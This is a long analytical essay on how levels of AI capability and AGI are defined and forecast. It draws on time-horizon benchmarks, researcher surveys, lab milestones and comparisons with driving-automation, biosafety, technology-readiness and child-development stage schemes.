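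Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on how AI companies use their own models. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than people infer from benchmarks, because real work is messier and benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers. METR itself has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks it. Naam's evidence is a reason not to use a coding horizon to measure research ability, but that horizon could still be correct for the tasks in METR's test.

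### The definition of AGI

People can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement.

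| Family | What counts as an achievement | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | Yes |
| Capability ontology | A place in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| Psychometric | A profile across human mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undetermined without evidence about labour |

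The paper also considers a sixth position, which holds that "AGI" is not a precise enough term for a yes-or-no answer.

The claim holds under a performance definition, which requires only "many" tasks, but not under a psychometric one, because a system can outperform an educated adult on many tasks and still lack an ability that every adult has, as GPT-5 did when it scored zero for storing new memories. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines a lenient measure with a comparison to well-educated adults, which belongs to a much more demanding test.

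The paper's only author chose the definitions, grouped them and did the scoring, and says that independent scorers still need to try the method. The count of one family in five means little, because splitting the performance family in two would mean that two families in six support the claim. The paper's evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in an ARC-AGI competition had solved 24% of a private set of problems. OpenAI now reports scores of at least 95% for Astra on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, so at least the skill-acquisition verdict might be different today.

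The paper's more important argument, which doesn't depend on the scoring, is that percentiles of performance, a profile of mental abilities and efficiency at learning are three different quantities. More testing therefore can't make them converge, as it would three estimates of one quantity. The definitions could still give the same result for a particular system. A calculator fails all of them, and a machine that learned every human skill as quickly as people do, and then did all human work better, would presumably satisfy them all. They give different results for the systems in between, including those people are now arguing about.

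Astra's release produced such an argument. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". ARC Prize, which had just published Astra's 99.9% score, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human skills lack. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and a score on puzzle games is little evidence for or against a system's ability to do that work.

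## How forecasts depend on the way a level is defined

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI would also disagree about whether a forecast of AGI by 2026 had come true. A forecast needs a rule for deciding when a system has reached the level, and changing that rule can move the date by more than several years.

### Every task and every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some participants estimated when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when AI would reach "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility,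 not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

The survey puts full automation of labor 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence, although the two milestones look nearly identical. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as diagnosing, operating and talking to patients, and combining these is also a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what part of the job they could fail at. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

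The 69-year gap probably doesn't come from a difference between the respondents, because the survey assigned questions at random and both groups were large (1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations). Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but point to two differences between the questions. One is that only people who got the task question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could make the date for tasks earlier, though people would have to expect very severe disruption for it to account for the whole gap.

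The other difference is that, before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This plausibly has a larger effect, since someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical tasks.

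Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the newest survey round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The gap has narrowed, but the researchers still cannot fully explain it.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
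| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for tasks moved 19 years earlier over eight years of rapid progress, but switching from tasks to occupations moves the date by at least 56 years in every round.

Even for a single milestone, the forecast date depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the participants named the year by which they thought the probability would reach 50%, and the other half gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away among participants who named a year and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

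AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that others have reported the forecast date for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations, and it combines the two in a single estimate. This is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event in different words, but if respondents pictured two different events, the combined date isn't a forecast of either.

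### Who decides that AI has reached a level

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to make its milestones checkable by listing tests. Its question about the first "weakly general AI" has required a single system that can pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Its question about the "first general AI system" has required a system that can pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, do well in many academic subjects and in programming, and assemble a model car from instructions.

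A system has to meet every condition on the list, so if it meets condition $i$ at time $T_i$, it reaches the milestone at

$$T = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n)$$

When a list of tests defines a level, the forecast date depends on the hardest test. For the "first general AI system", that could easily be assembling the model car, in which case the forecast is mostly about robotics. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't assemble the car would not count. Lists of tests also leave some room for dispute. The Turing test for "weakly general AI" is of the type used for the Loebner Prize, a contest no longer held, so someone has to decide which other test is equivalent.

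Forecasts can also come from a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked experts to predict what share of the panel will later say that a given scenario best matches reality. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* describes how easy the answer is to misread. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to the "rapid" scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

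When a definition comes without a test or a panel, researchers may disagree even about whether AI meets it now. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but these researchers had the same definition and access to the same AI systems. Unless they can agree on whether AGI exists now, they would have trouble agreeing later on when it arrived.

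### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including an "automated coder". An AI is an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project also describes the milestone as full automation of coding, which is stricter. Suppose AI alone could do 80 of a company's 100 coding tasks and people alone could do 70. The company might prefer to keep the AI, but it would still need people for the other 20.

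No company is likely to face this choice, so the forecasters used METR's time horizon at 80% success as a stand-in. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had switched to METR's revised tasks, added new models, and shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

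A simple calculation can separate the shorter requirement from the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With 2,000 working hours in a year, it takes 12.3 doublings to get from there to three years and 10.7 to get to one. If the doubling time stays constant, the total wait is:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
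| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

Together the changes bring the date forward by about 25 months. The shorter requirement accounts for 6 to 9 of those months, roughly a quarter to a third, depending on which change comes first. The project's own model is more complicated and gives earlier dates, partly because it allows doublings to speed up. Eli Lifland's forecast also suggests the faster trend mattered more. His median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update lists no cut in his requirement.

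Kokotajlo kept his definition of "automated coder" but cut the time-horizon requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This was also a response to evidence, but about how time horizons relate to the milestone. That relationship is much harder to check than a doubling time, since no model was anywhere near a horizon of one year.

By August, the forecasters had begun to doubt the stand-in itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If the uplift is $U_0$ today, the milestone requires $U^{*}$, and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

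$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{U^{*}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Together they give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

The date is much more sensitive to the figure used for today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in a survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a self-assessment of this size likely overstated. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo takes from a METR study as something like a lower bound, would lengthen the wait to 44 months. The new measure defines the start of the level more clearly, but it makes the date more uncertain.

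The August update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The project's earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some forecasters had assumed they did not. If a date now passes after governments or companies have slowed AI development, that will not show that the forecast was wrong.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a different milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Its forecast for this milestone is 2027, if there is no substantial slowdown. The headline date moved from mid-2028 to 2027, but the forecast changed by more than that, because the new milestone covers research as well as coding.

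Several methods give dates for the superhuman researcher that range from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolates the share of work at each of Anthropic's automation levels, so its result depends partly on how Anthropic's models distinguish "Collaborates" from "Leads". Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He is discussing the same milestone, so the disagreement is about the pace of AI.

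### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In this form, the definition gives a task length but no success rate and no limit on how much people may help.

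Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. If agents completed 60 out of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help. Whether OpenAI has its intern depends on whether tasks completed with human help count. The tasks in the definition are also longer than these.

OpenAI has also published success rates for tasks of different lengths in its own research. Naam calculates from these data that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's curve, with $\beta$ between 0.58 and 1, the models would complete only 4% to 23% of tasks that take three working days. The real curve may have a different shape, but the claim probably holds only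 if people help or if occasional success is enough.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Human interns would fail some of them too, so these failures do not refute OpenAI's claim. Testing the claim would require knowing how many failures would disprove it.

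Heavy use of AI agents doesn't settle whether a level has been reached either. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by November. But agents are cheap to run in parallel, so a researcher might have five of them try the same problem and keep one answer.

### Levels defined by speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposes defining levels by how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. He measures the speedup against the AI available to the public in January 2023, and assumes the company has about six months to learn to use the new system and can spend as much on running it as on salaries.

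Greenblatt's next level is a 10x AI. Above that is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. The level after that is an AI that is superhuman in general. The scale therefore switches from measuring speed-ups to comparing AI with people. Greenblatt guesses that the expert-beating AI might speed up research labour more than 30 times, but he calls this very unclear because it would depend on cost and on how much research can run in parallel. If the speed-up turned out to be less than 10 times, a system could reach the higher level without meeting the definition of the lower one.

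The main objection to speed-up as a measure of AI is that it depends on much besides the AI's ability. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from using more chips. Greenblatt measures the speed-up of labour, instead of the speed-up of progress as a whole, to keep most of these factors out. He estimates the overall effect separately, and his calculation amounts to

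$$S = \tfrac{2}{5}\,[\,1+(Y-1)(1-c)\,] + \tfrac{3}{5}$$

where $S$ is the speed-up of AI progress, $Y$ is the speed-up of labour, and $c$ is the share of the gain that the company loses because it lacks computing power. The formula assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better software and that only this part speeds up. With his guess of 25% for $c$, a 3x AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast.

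Suppose a level begins when AI doubles the pace of progress. A company that loses none of the gain to computing shortages would need a 3.5x AI, and one that loses half would need a 6x AI. If both had a 4x AI, only the first company would have reached the level.

Anthropic uses a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Naam describes as AI doubling the pace of progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic expects it may soon meet this threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was already advancing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, so on these figures AI alone had not doubled Anthropic's pace.

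That 80% is hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration but don't settle how much came from AI. A forecast of when Anthropic will cross its threshold therefore depends partly on how much of the acceleration the company attributes to AI.

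Measuring only labour avoids some of these problems but raises another, which a commenter put to Greenblatt. Developers train reasoning models with data and ratings from other AI systems. If staff working twice as fast could not have trained these models without that help, then a fairly old model had already more than doubled the value of their labour, yet it was far from what Greenblatt means by a 2x AI. He replied that he counts only work that employees would do or typically do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise.

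The commenter then raised the opposite problem. An AI might be mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training tasks for other models that progress speeds up sharply. Under the narrower definition, it would rank below a 2x AI. The commenter thought this unlikely in the near future, and suggested that an AI could also qualify by making overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. This would include such a system but bring back the dependence on computing power and spending that Greenblatt had tried to avoid.

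## Where comparisons with other staged systems fail

People who propose levels for AI often point to a numbered scheme from another field. That scheme depends on assumptions that may hold for cars, microbes, spacecraft or children but not for AI.

### Driving automation

Morris and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation as a model for their "Levels of AGI". They argue that a standard set of levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving vehicles, and that AGI needs something similar.

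The driving levels come from SAE International's J3016 standard. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides the work of driving between a person and a system.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system reaches its limits | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | No system |
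| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Under set conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Under set conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when asked | Under set conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Under set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical skilled driver could drive |

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal" and writes that a higher number does not imply greater merit, more sophisticated technology or later deployment. It also forbids fractional levels, such as Level 2.5.

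Calling the levels "nominal" goes too far in Stevens's sense of the word. From each row of the table to the next, the system does more of the work and none of it returns to the driver, so swapping the numbers 1 and 4 would lose information. Elsewhere in the document, SAE International describes categories that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels". This is compatible with calling the levels nominal if their order concerns only who does which part of the driving, not how well the system drives.

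Suppose one car can cross a city by itself, turning at junctions and obeying traffic lights, as long as its driver watches the road. A second car can drive itself only in slow motorway traffic, but its driver may read a book until the car signals them to take over. The first car is at Level 2 and the second at Level 3, although the first does much harder driving. The second car is at a higher level because its makers decided to rely on it without constant supervision.

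Carmakers often call the first kind of system "Level 2+", a label that the standard forbids. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) that regulators should define the term and treat such cars like Level 3 cars. He reasons that people are bad at supervising a machine that almost never fails. A better system can therefore make the driver's part of the job harder, and the car and driver together may be no safer. This also matters for any AI scheme that grades work shared by people and machines, since a more capable machine may not improve the joint result.

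The levels of driving automation also did not arrive in numerical order. Templeton, who once worked on Google's self-driving car project, gives the history in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). Prototypes that would count as Level 4 completed races organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005 and 2007. The first commercial vehicle, a slow shuttle with no controls for its passengers, would also count as Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later and used entirely different technology.

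Templeton believes that driver assistance and driverless cars are two technologies with some parts in common, and that numbering them as levels encouraged people to see driver assistance as an early form of the driverless car. Tesla disagrees and has tried to develop its driver assistance into a driverless system. If it succeeds, it will show that the lower levels can lead to the higher ones, though the shuttle already shows that they don't have to.

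The standard also differs from a scheme of capability levels in how a system gets its level. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns one according to what it designed the feature to do. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 3 system stays at Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over falls asleep.

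Driving levels can be assigned by the developer's intent because they describe who is responsible for what. "Competent AGI" can't be assigned this way, because a developer can't make a model as good as the median skilled adult by intending it to be. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks for each of their levels to measure how well a model performs, which the driving levels don't measure.

The comparison with the driving scale works much better for the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues, but how a person and a system share a task still shows little about the system's ability. Morris and colleagues expect that an Expert narrow system, or even an Emerging general one, could serve as a "Consultant." They also think a fully self-driving car would probably be at Level 4 or 5 among narrow systems, so even the top of the driving scale doesn't correspond to a single level on their capability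 scale.

The driving levels meet the membership condition for a stage fairly well, since the standard gives each feature exactly one level, though a single car can have several features at different levels. They also mark a real break in the driver's duties, because at Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road. But they fail the condition that each level include the abilities of the levels below it, since a Level 3 system may be unable to do the driving that a Level 2 system does.

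The driving levels may also be a poor example of clear discussion. Koopman wrote his *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) because he found too much of what people said about the standard misleading or wrong. SAE's summary, *automated driving*, had stated by 2016 that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction, yet Koopman complained in 2022 that carmakers still talked of climbing from Level 2 to 3 to 4, as if the levels were a ladder. People see a path in numbered levels so readily that a disclaimer does little to stop them.

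### Biosafety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but laboratories use two scales. One sorts organisms into risk groups, which according to Kansas State University's *Risk Groups* reflect an organism's ability to infect and cause disease, the severity of the disease, and whether effective prevention and treatment exist. The other, the biosafety levels, grades precautions. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* describes these levels as prescribing procedures and containment, from Level 1 for the least harmful organisms to Level 4.

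Risk groups and biosafety levels both run from 1 to 4, so people can easily confuse them. The University of Illinois warns its researchers that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels, and that a risk assessment is needed to determine how closely the two match in each case.

The biosafety level for work with anthrax depends on the amount of bacteria and the procedure. American guidance recommends Level 2 precautions for diagnosing the disease from a patient's sample, but Level 3 for growing the bacterium in large quantities or doing work that is likely to put it into the air. Bickell points out in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that even the bacterium's risk group varies, with some countries putting it in Risk Group 2 and others in Risk Group 3. Assessors consider, among other things, whether treatments are available and whether the organism already occurs in their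 country. A new treatment could therefore lower an organism's risk group without changing the organism.

A developer likewise has to ask how dangerous a model is and what precautions a particular use of it needs. Anthropic used one label for both questions in the first version of its policy and separated them in 2024.

Suppose a developer knows that Model A could help someone make a weapon, and keeps it on an isolated computer that ten vetted researchers can use. Model B is less capable but available to everyone, and the developer protects it with filters, account checks and constant monitoring. If the developer assigns levels by danger, A gets the higher level, and a reader may wrongly conclude that B needs little protection. If the developer assigns them by amount of protection, B gets the higher level and looks more dangerous. A reader who doesn't know which rule the developer used can't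 tell from the level how dangerous a model is or how much protection it has.

A combined label also makes trends hard to interpret. If a company's models move from Level 2 to Level 3, they may have become more capable, or the company may have offered the same abilities to more people. The level can also change with society's defences. A model that is good at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw becomes less dangerous once most users have installed a patch, just as a disease becomes less dangerous once there is a vaccine.

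The comparison with biosafety levels holds up well in one respect. A chart from North Dakota State University, based on an earlier edition of the American biosafety manual, assigns Level 4 precautions to close relatives of organisms that already require them, until enough data exist to reconsider. It also assigns them to related organisms whose risk of transmission is unknown. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

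The precautions have a cumulative order. In the same chart, Level 4 starts from the Level 3 practices and adds others, such as changing clothes before entering and showering before leaving. But an organism in a higher risk group doesn't have all the abilities of those in lower groups. Salmonella, in Risk Group 2, can multiply in undercooked chicken, but the Ebola virus, in Risk Group 4, can't. Organisms in the same group may also share little except the degree of danger. So if AI levels grade danger, they lack both cumulative order and internal unity.

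Biologists can also classify many organisms from a long record of the diseases those organisms have caused. AI developers usually lack such a record because they have to rate a new model before the public has used it.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was mature enough for a mission. The scale now has nine levels. At Level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At Level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work, and at Level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory. Levels 5 and 6 require tests in a "relevant environment", one that resembles the conditions of actual use. Level 7 requires a prototype that works in those conditions, and at Level 9 the technology has succeeded on a mission.

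This order makes sense because engineers are developing one planned product for a known use. If they are designing a heat shield for a Mars probe, they can calculate how fast the probe will enter the atmosphere and how hot the shield will get, and then decide whether a furnace on Earth is a relevant environment. Without the mission, they could not know what the shield had to withstand.

The scale is hard to apply even when a technology's use is known. In 2015 Alison Olechowski, Steven Eppinger and Nitin Joglekar interviewed people at seven organisations that used it and identified 15 difficulties. They grouped these under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the assessments. Engineers rate parts separately, but many failures arise where the parts meet. Ratings also depend on whether the assessor judges a test to have been realistic enough. And a rating measures how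 far a technology has come but not how hard the next step will be, so one project at Level 5 may be a year from completion and another ten years.

A rating can also stop being valid when a system is put to a new use, even if the system itself hasn't changed. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, and a number became too large for the space the software reserved for it. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

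Researchers have tried to adapt the readiness scale to AI. In 2021 Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality, so a technology could be at a high level for a narrow version of its task and a much lower level for a broad version. For example, speech recognition might be ready for short commands in a quiet room long before it was ready for several people arguing in a noisy one. Alexander Lavin and colleagues published a version for machine learning in 2022. It lets a project return to an earlier level when later work exposes a problem, whereas the ordinary scale makes such a return look like a failure.

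Both changes are sensible, but they leave open what the known use of a general system would be. A model might be at Level 9 for summarising letters, Level 6 for checking contracts and Level 4 for running a chemistry laboratory. Its overall level would depend on whether the assessor took the highest, the lowest or an average. If its intended use were "any intellectual task", no test environment would be relevant to all of that use, and the model might never get past Level 4.

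The stages can also occur out of order. A developer may release a general model to millions of people before anybody has thought of some of its uses. If someone then discovers that it can plan laboratory experiments and begins to rely on it, the model is in operational use for a task that nobody has tested it on in realistic conditions. This is normal for software that people can put to new uses at no cost, whereas a space agency tries hard to avoid relying on a heat shield before testing it in such conditions.

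The main condition that readiness levels fail is definite membership, because a level has no clear meaning until someone names the use. Once someone does, the scale can be useful again. For example, a hospital could reasonably ask whether a model is at Level 7 for drafting discharge letters there.

### Child development

The comparison with children comes closest to treating AI levels as true stages. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student. Comparisons like this suggest that the next model will have the abilities people have at the next age.

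Psychologists have argued for decades about whether even children develop in stages. In the best-known theory, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into four stages: sensorimotor (up to about age 2), preoperational (to about 7), concrete operational (to about 11), and formal operational (after that). In one of his tests, an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. A typical four-year-old thinks there is now more water, while a typical eight-year-old understands that the amount is the same, an understanding psychologists call conservation. Piaget thought this change reflected a new structure of thought, such as the ability to undo the pouring mentally, and that this structure would also appear in how the child handled other problems.

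In 1971 the psychologist John Flavell examined four claims that a stage theory commits its supporters to: each stage has an underlying structure, moving between stages is a change in kind, the change is abrupt, and the abilities of a stage appear together. He found the last two hard to defend in their strict forms. Children usually take a long time to master an ability after they first show it, and they may still be improving at it when the next stage is supposed to have begun.

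Conservation itself is a problem for the idea that abilities appear together. Children typically grasp at 7 or 8 that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay, at 9 or 10 that it doesn't change the weight, and at 11 or 12 that it doesn't change the volume. The reasoning seems to be identical each time. Piaget called these gaps horizontal *décalage*, but the name doesn't explain why children who can reason this way about one problem take years to do so about similar ones.

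There is also evidence that abilities develop together. In 1969 Rochel Gelman trained five-year-olds who failed conservation tests to pay attention to number and length and ignore misleading features. They improved at conserving number and length, and many also began to conserve amounts of liquid and clay, which the training had not covered. Abilities that improve together probably have something in common. But the result also counts against a strict timetable, because a short course of training produced abilities that were supposed to appear only at a later stage.

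### Describing a stage and explaining it

Charles Brainerd raised a different objection in 1978, arguing that a stage explains behaviour only if the theory names a cause of the change and gives a way to measure that cause separately from the behaviour. In his view, Piaget's stages only described how children's behaviour changes with age. Suppose a psychologist says that a girl fails the water test because she is preoperational. If the only evidence that she is preoperational is that she fails such tests, the explanation just restates the observation.

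Explanations that cite AI levels can easily be circular in the same way. "It can work alone for days because it is a Level 3 Agent" explains nothing if the model was rated Level 3 because it can work alone for days. OpenAI's log-perplexity scores come closer to meeting Brainerd's standard, since the company can measure them without testing the abilities they are meant to explain. They would meet it fully only if they predicted new abilities in advance.

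Brainerd also argued that some of Piaget's fixed sequences could not have occurred in any other order. If a later ability consists of an earlier one plus something more, no child could acquire them in the opposite order, so finding the expected order reveals nothing about development. For example, a child can't learn to count to 20 before she can count to 10. The percentiles in "Levels of AGI" are ordered in the same way. A sequence is informative only if it could have turned out otherwise, such as understanding conservation of number before conservation of weight, or speaking before walking.

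Brainerd's paper appeared with replies from other psychologists, many of whom did not want to give up stages. A purely descriptive stage can still be useful. A teacher who knows that most six-year-olds fail the water test can plan lessons accordingly without knowing the cause. Similarly, an AI level that only summarised what the systems in it could do would still help a buyer, provided those systems really shared the abilities.

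### The balance scale

Robert Siegler looked for development in the rules children follow, rather than in broad stages. In experiments published in 1976, he showed children a beam with pegs at equal distances on both sides of its centre. He put weights on the pegs while blocks held the beam still, and asked which side would go down if he took the blocks away. The correct method is to multiply each weight by its distance from the centre and compare the two sides. With three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the products are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down.

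Siegler proposed four rules. A child using Rule I considers only the number of weights. Under Rule II she also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III she always considers both but has to guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Rule IV is the correct method. Each rule predicts a different pattern of right answers:

| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
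|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, unequal distances | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight and distance conflict, and the heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Weight and distance conflict, and the side with more distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Weight and distance conflict, and the beam balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

He tested 120 people aged 5 to 17, and about nine in ten gave answers that fitted one of the rules. Most of the youngest used Rule I. As the rules predicted, older children did worse than younger ones on conflict problems where the heavier side went down. The older children had started to notice that distance mattered but didn't yet know how to combine it with weight.

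This is good evidence that children's methods can differ in kind, but it also shows that test scores can be a misleading measure of development. On the second row of the table, a child who progresses from Rule II to Rule III goes from always right to mostly wrong. In Guttman's test for a cumulative order, that would look like a reversal, although her understanding has improved. Similarly, a new AI model that fails a test its predecessor passed might have replaced a shortcut that happened to work with a better but unfinished method. Researchers could check this as Siegler did, by designing problems on which the two methods give different answers.

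Children who used the same rule were not always equally ready to learn the next one. Siegler gave practice on conflict problems to five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all used Rule I. Many of the older children advanced, but the younger ones hardly did. He then asked children to reproduce an arrangement of weights from memory. Five-year-olds usually got the number of weights right and the distances wrong, which suggested that they weren't noticing distance at all. After he taught them to notice it, they too could learn from the practice. A child's level therefore did not show whether the child noticed distance, even though this determined what the child could learn next.

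Siegler later doubted that a child has only one method at a time. Psychologists had believed that young schoolchildren usually add 3 and 6 by starting at the larger number and counting up, because average solution times fitted that method well. In a study published in 1987, he asked children after each sum how they had solved it. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of sums. On others they remembered the answer, counted from one, broke the problem into easier parts or guessed, and most children used several of these methods.

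He developed the picture of overlapping waves from such results. A child has several strategies at once. As she develops, she uses the good ones more and the poor ones less, though an old strategy may survive for years. On this picture, we can say how often she uses the best strategy, but we can't assign her a single stage. A language model that sometimes solves a problem by sound reasoning and sometimes by matching it to a familiar example would fit this picture well.

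### Testing for real jumps

Overlapping strategies suggest gradual change, but they don't rule out jumps. In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed a way to test for them. They borrowed a model from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions can produce sudden changes in behaviour. In the simplest suitable version, the stable levels of performance $x$ are among the solutions of

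$$x^3 - ax - b = 0$$

where $a$ and $b$ stand for influences that change gradually, such as a child's mental capacity and how misleading a problem looks. If $a$ is zero or negative, there is only one solution for each $b$, and performance changes smoothly. If $a$ is 3, there are two stable solutions whenever $b$ is between −2 and 2. As $b$ rises past 2, the lower one disappears and performance jumps from −1 to 2. If $b$ then falls, performance stays on the upper branch until $b$ reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2.

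The model makes three testable predictions. Scores should form two clusters with few in between, individuals should jump from one cluster to the other, and the point at which they jump should depend on the direction of change, an effect called hysteresis. For example, water can stay liquid for a while below 0°C, but once it freezes, the ice does not melt until it warms to 0°C.

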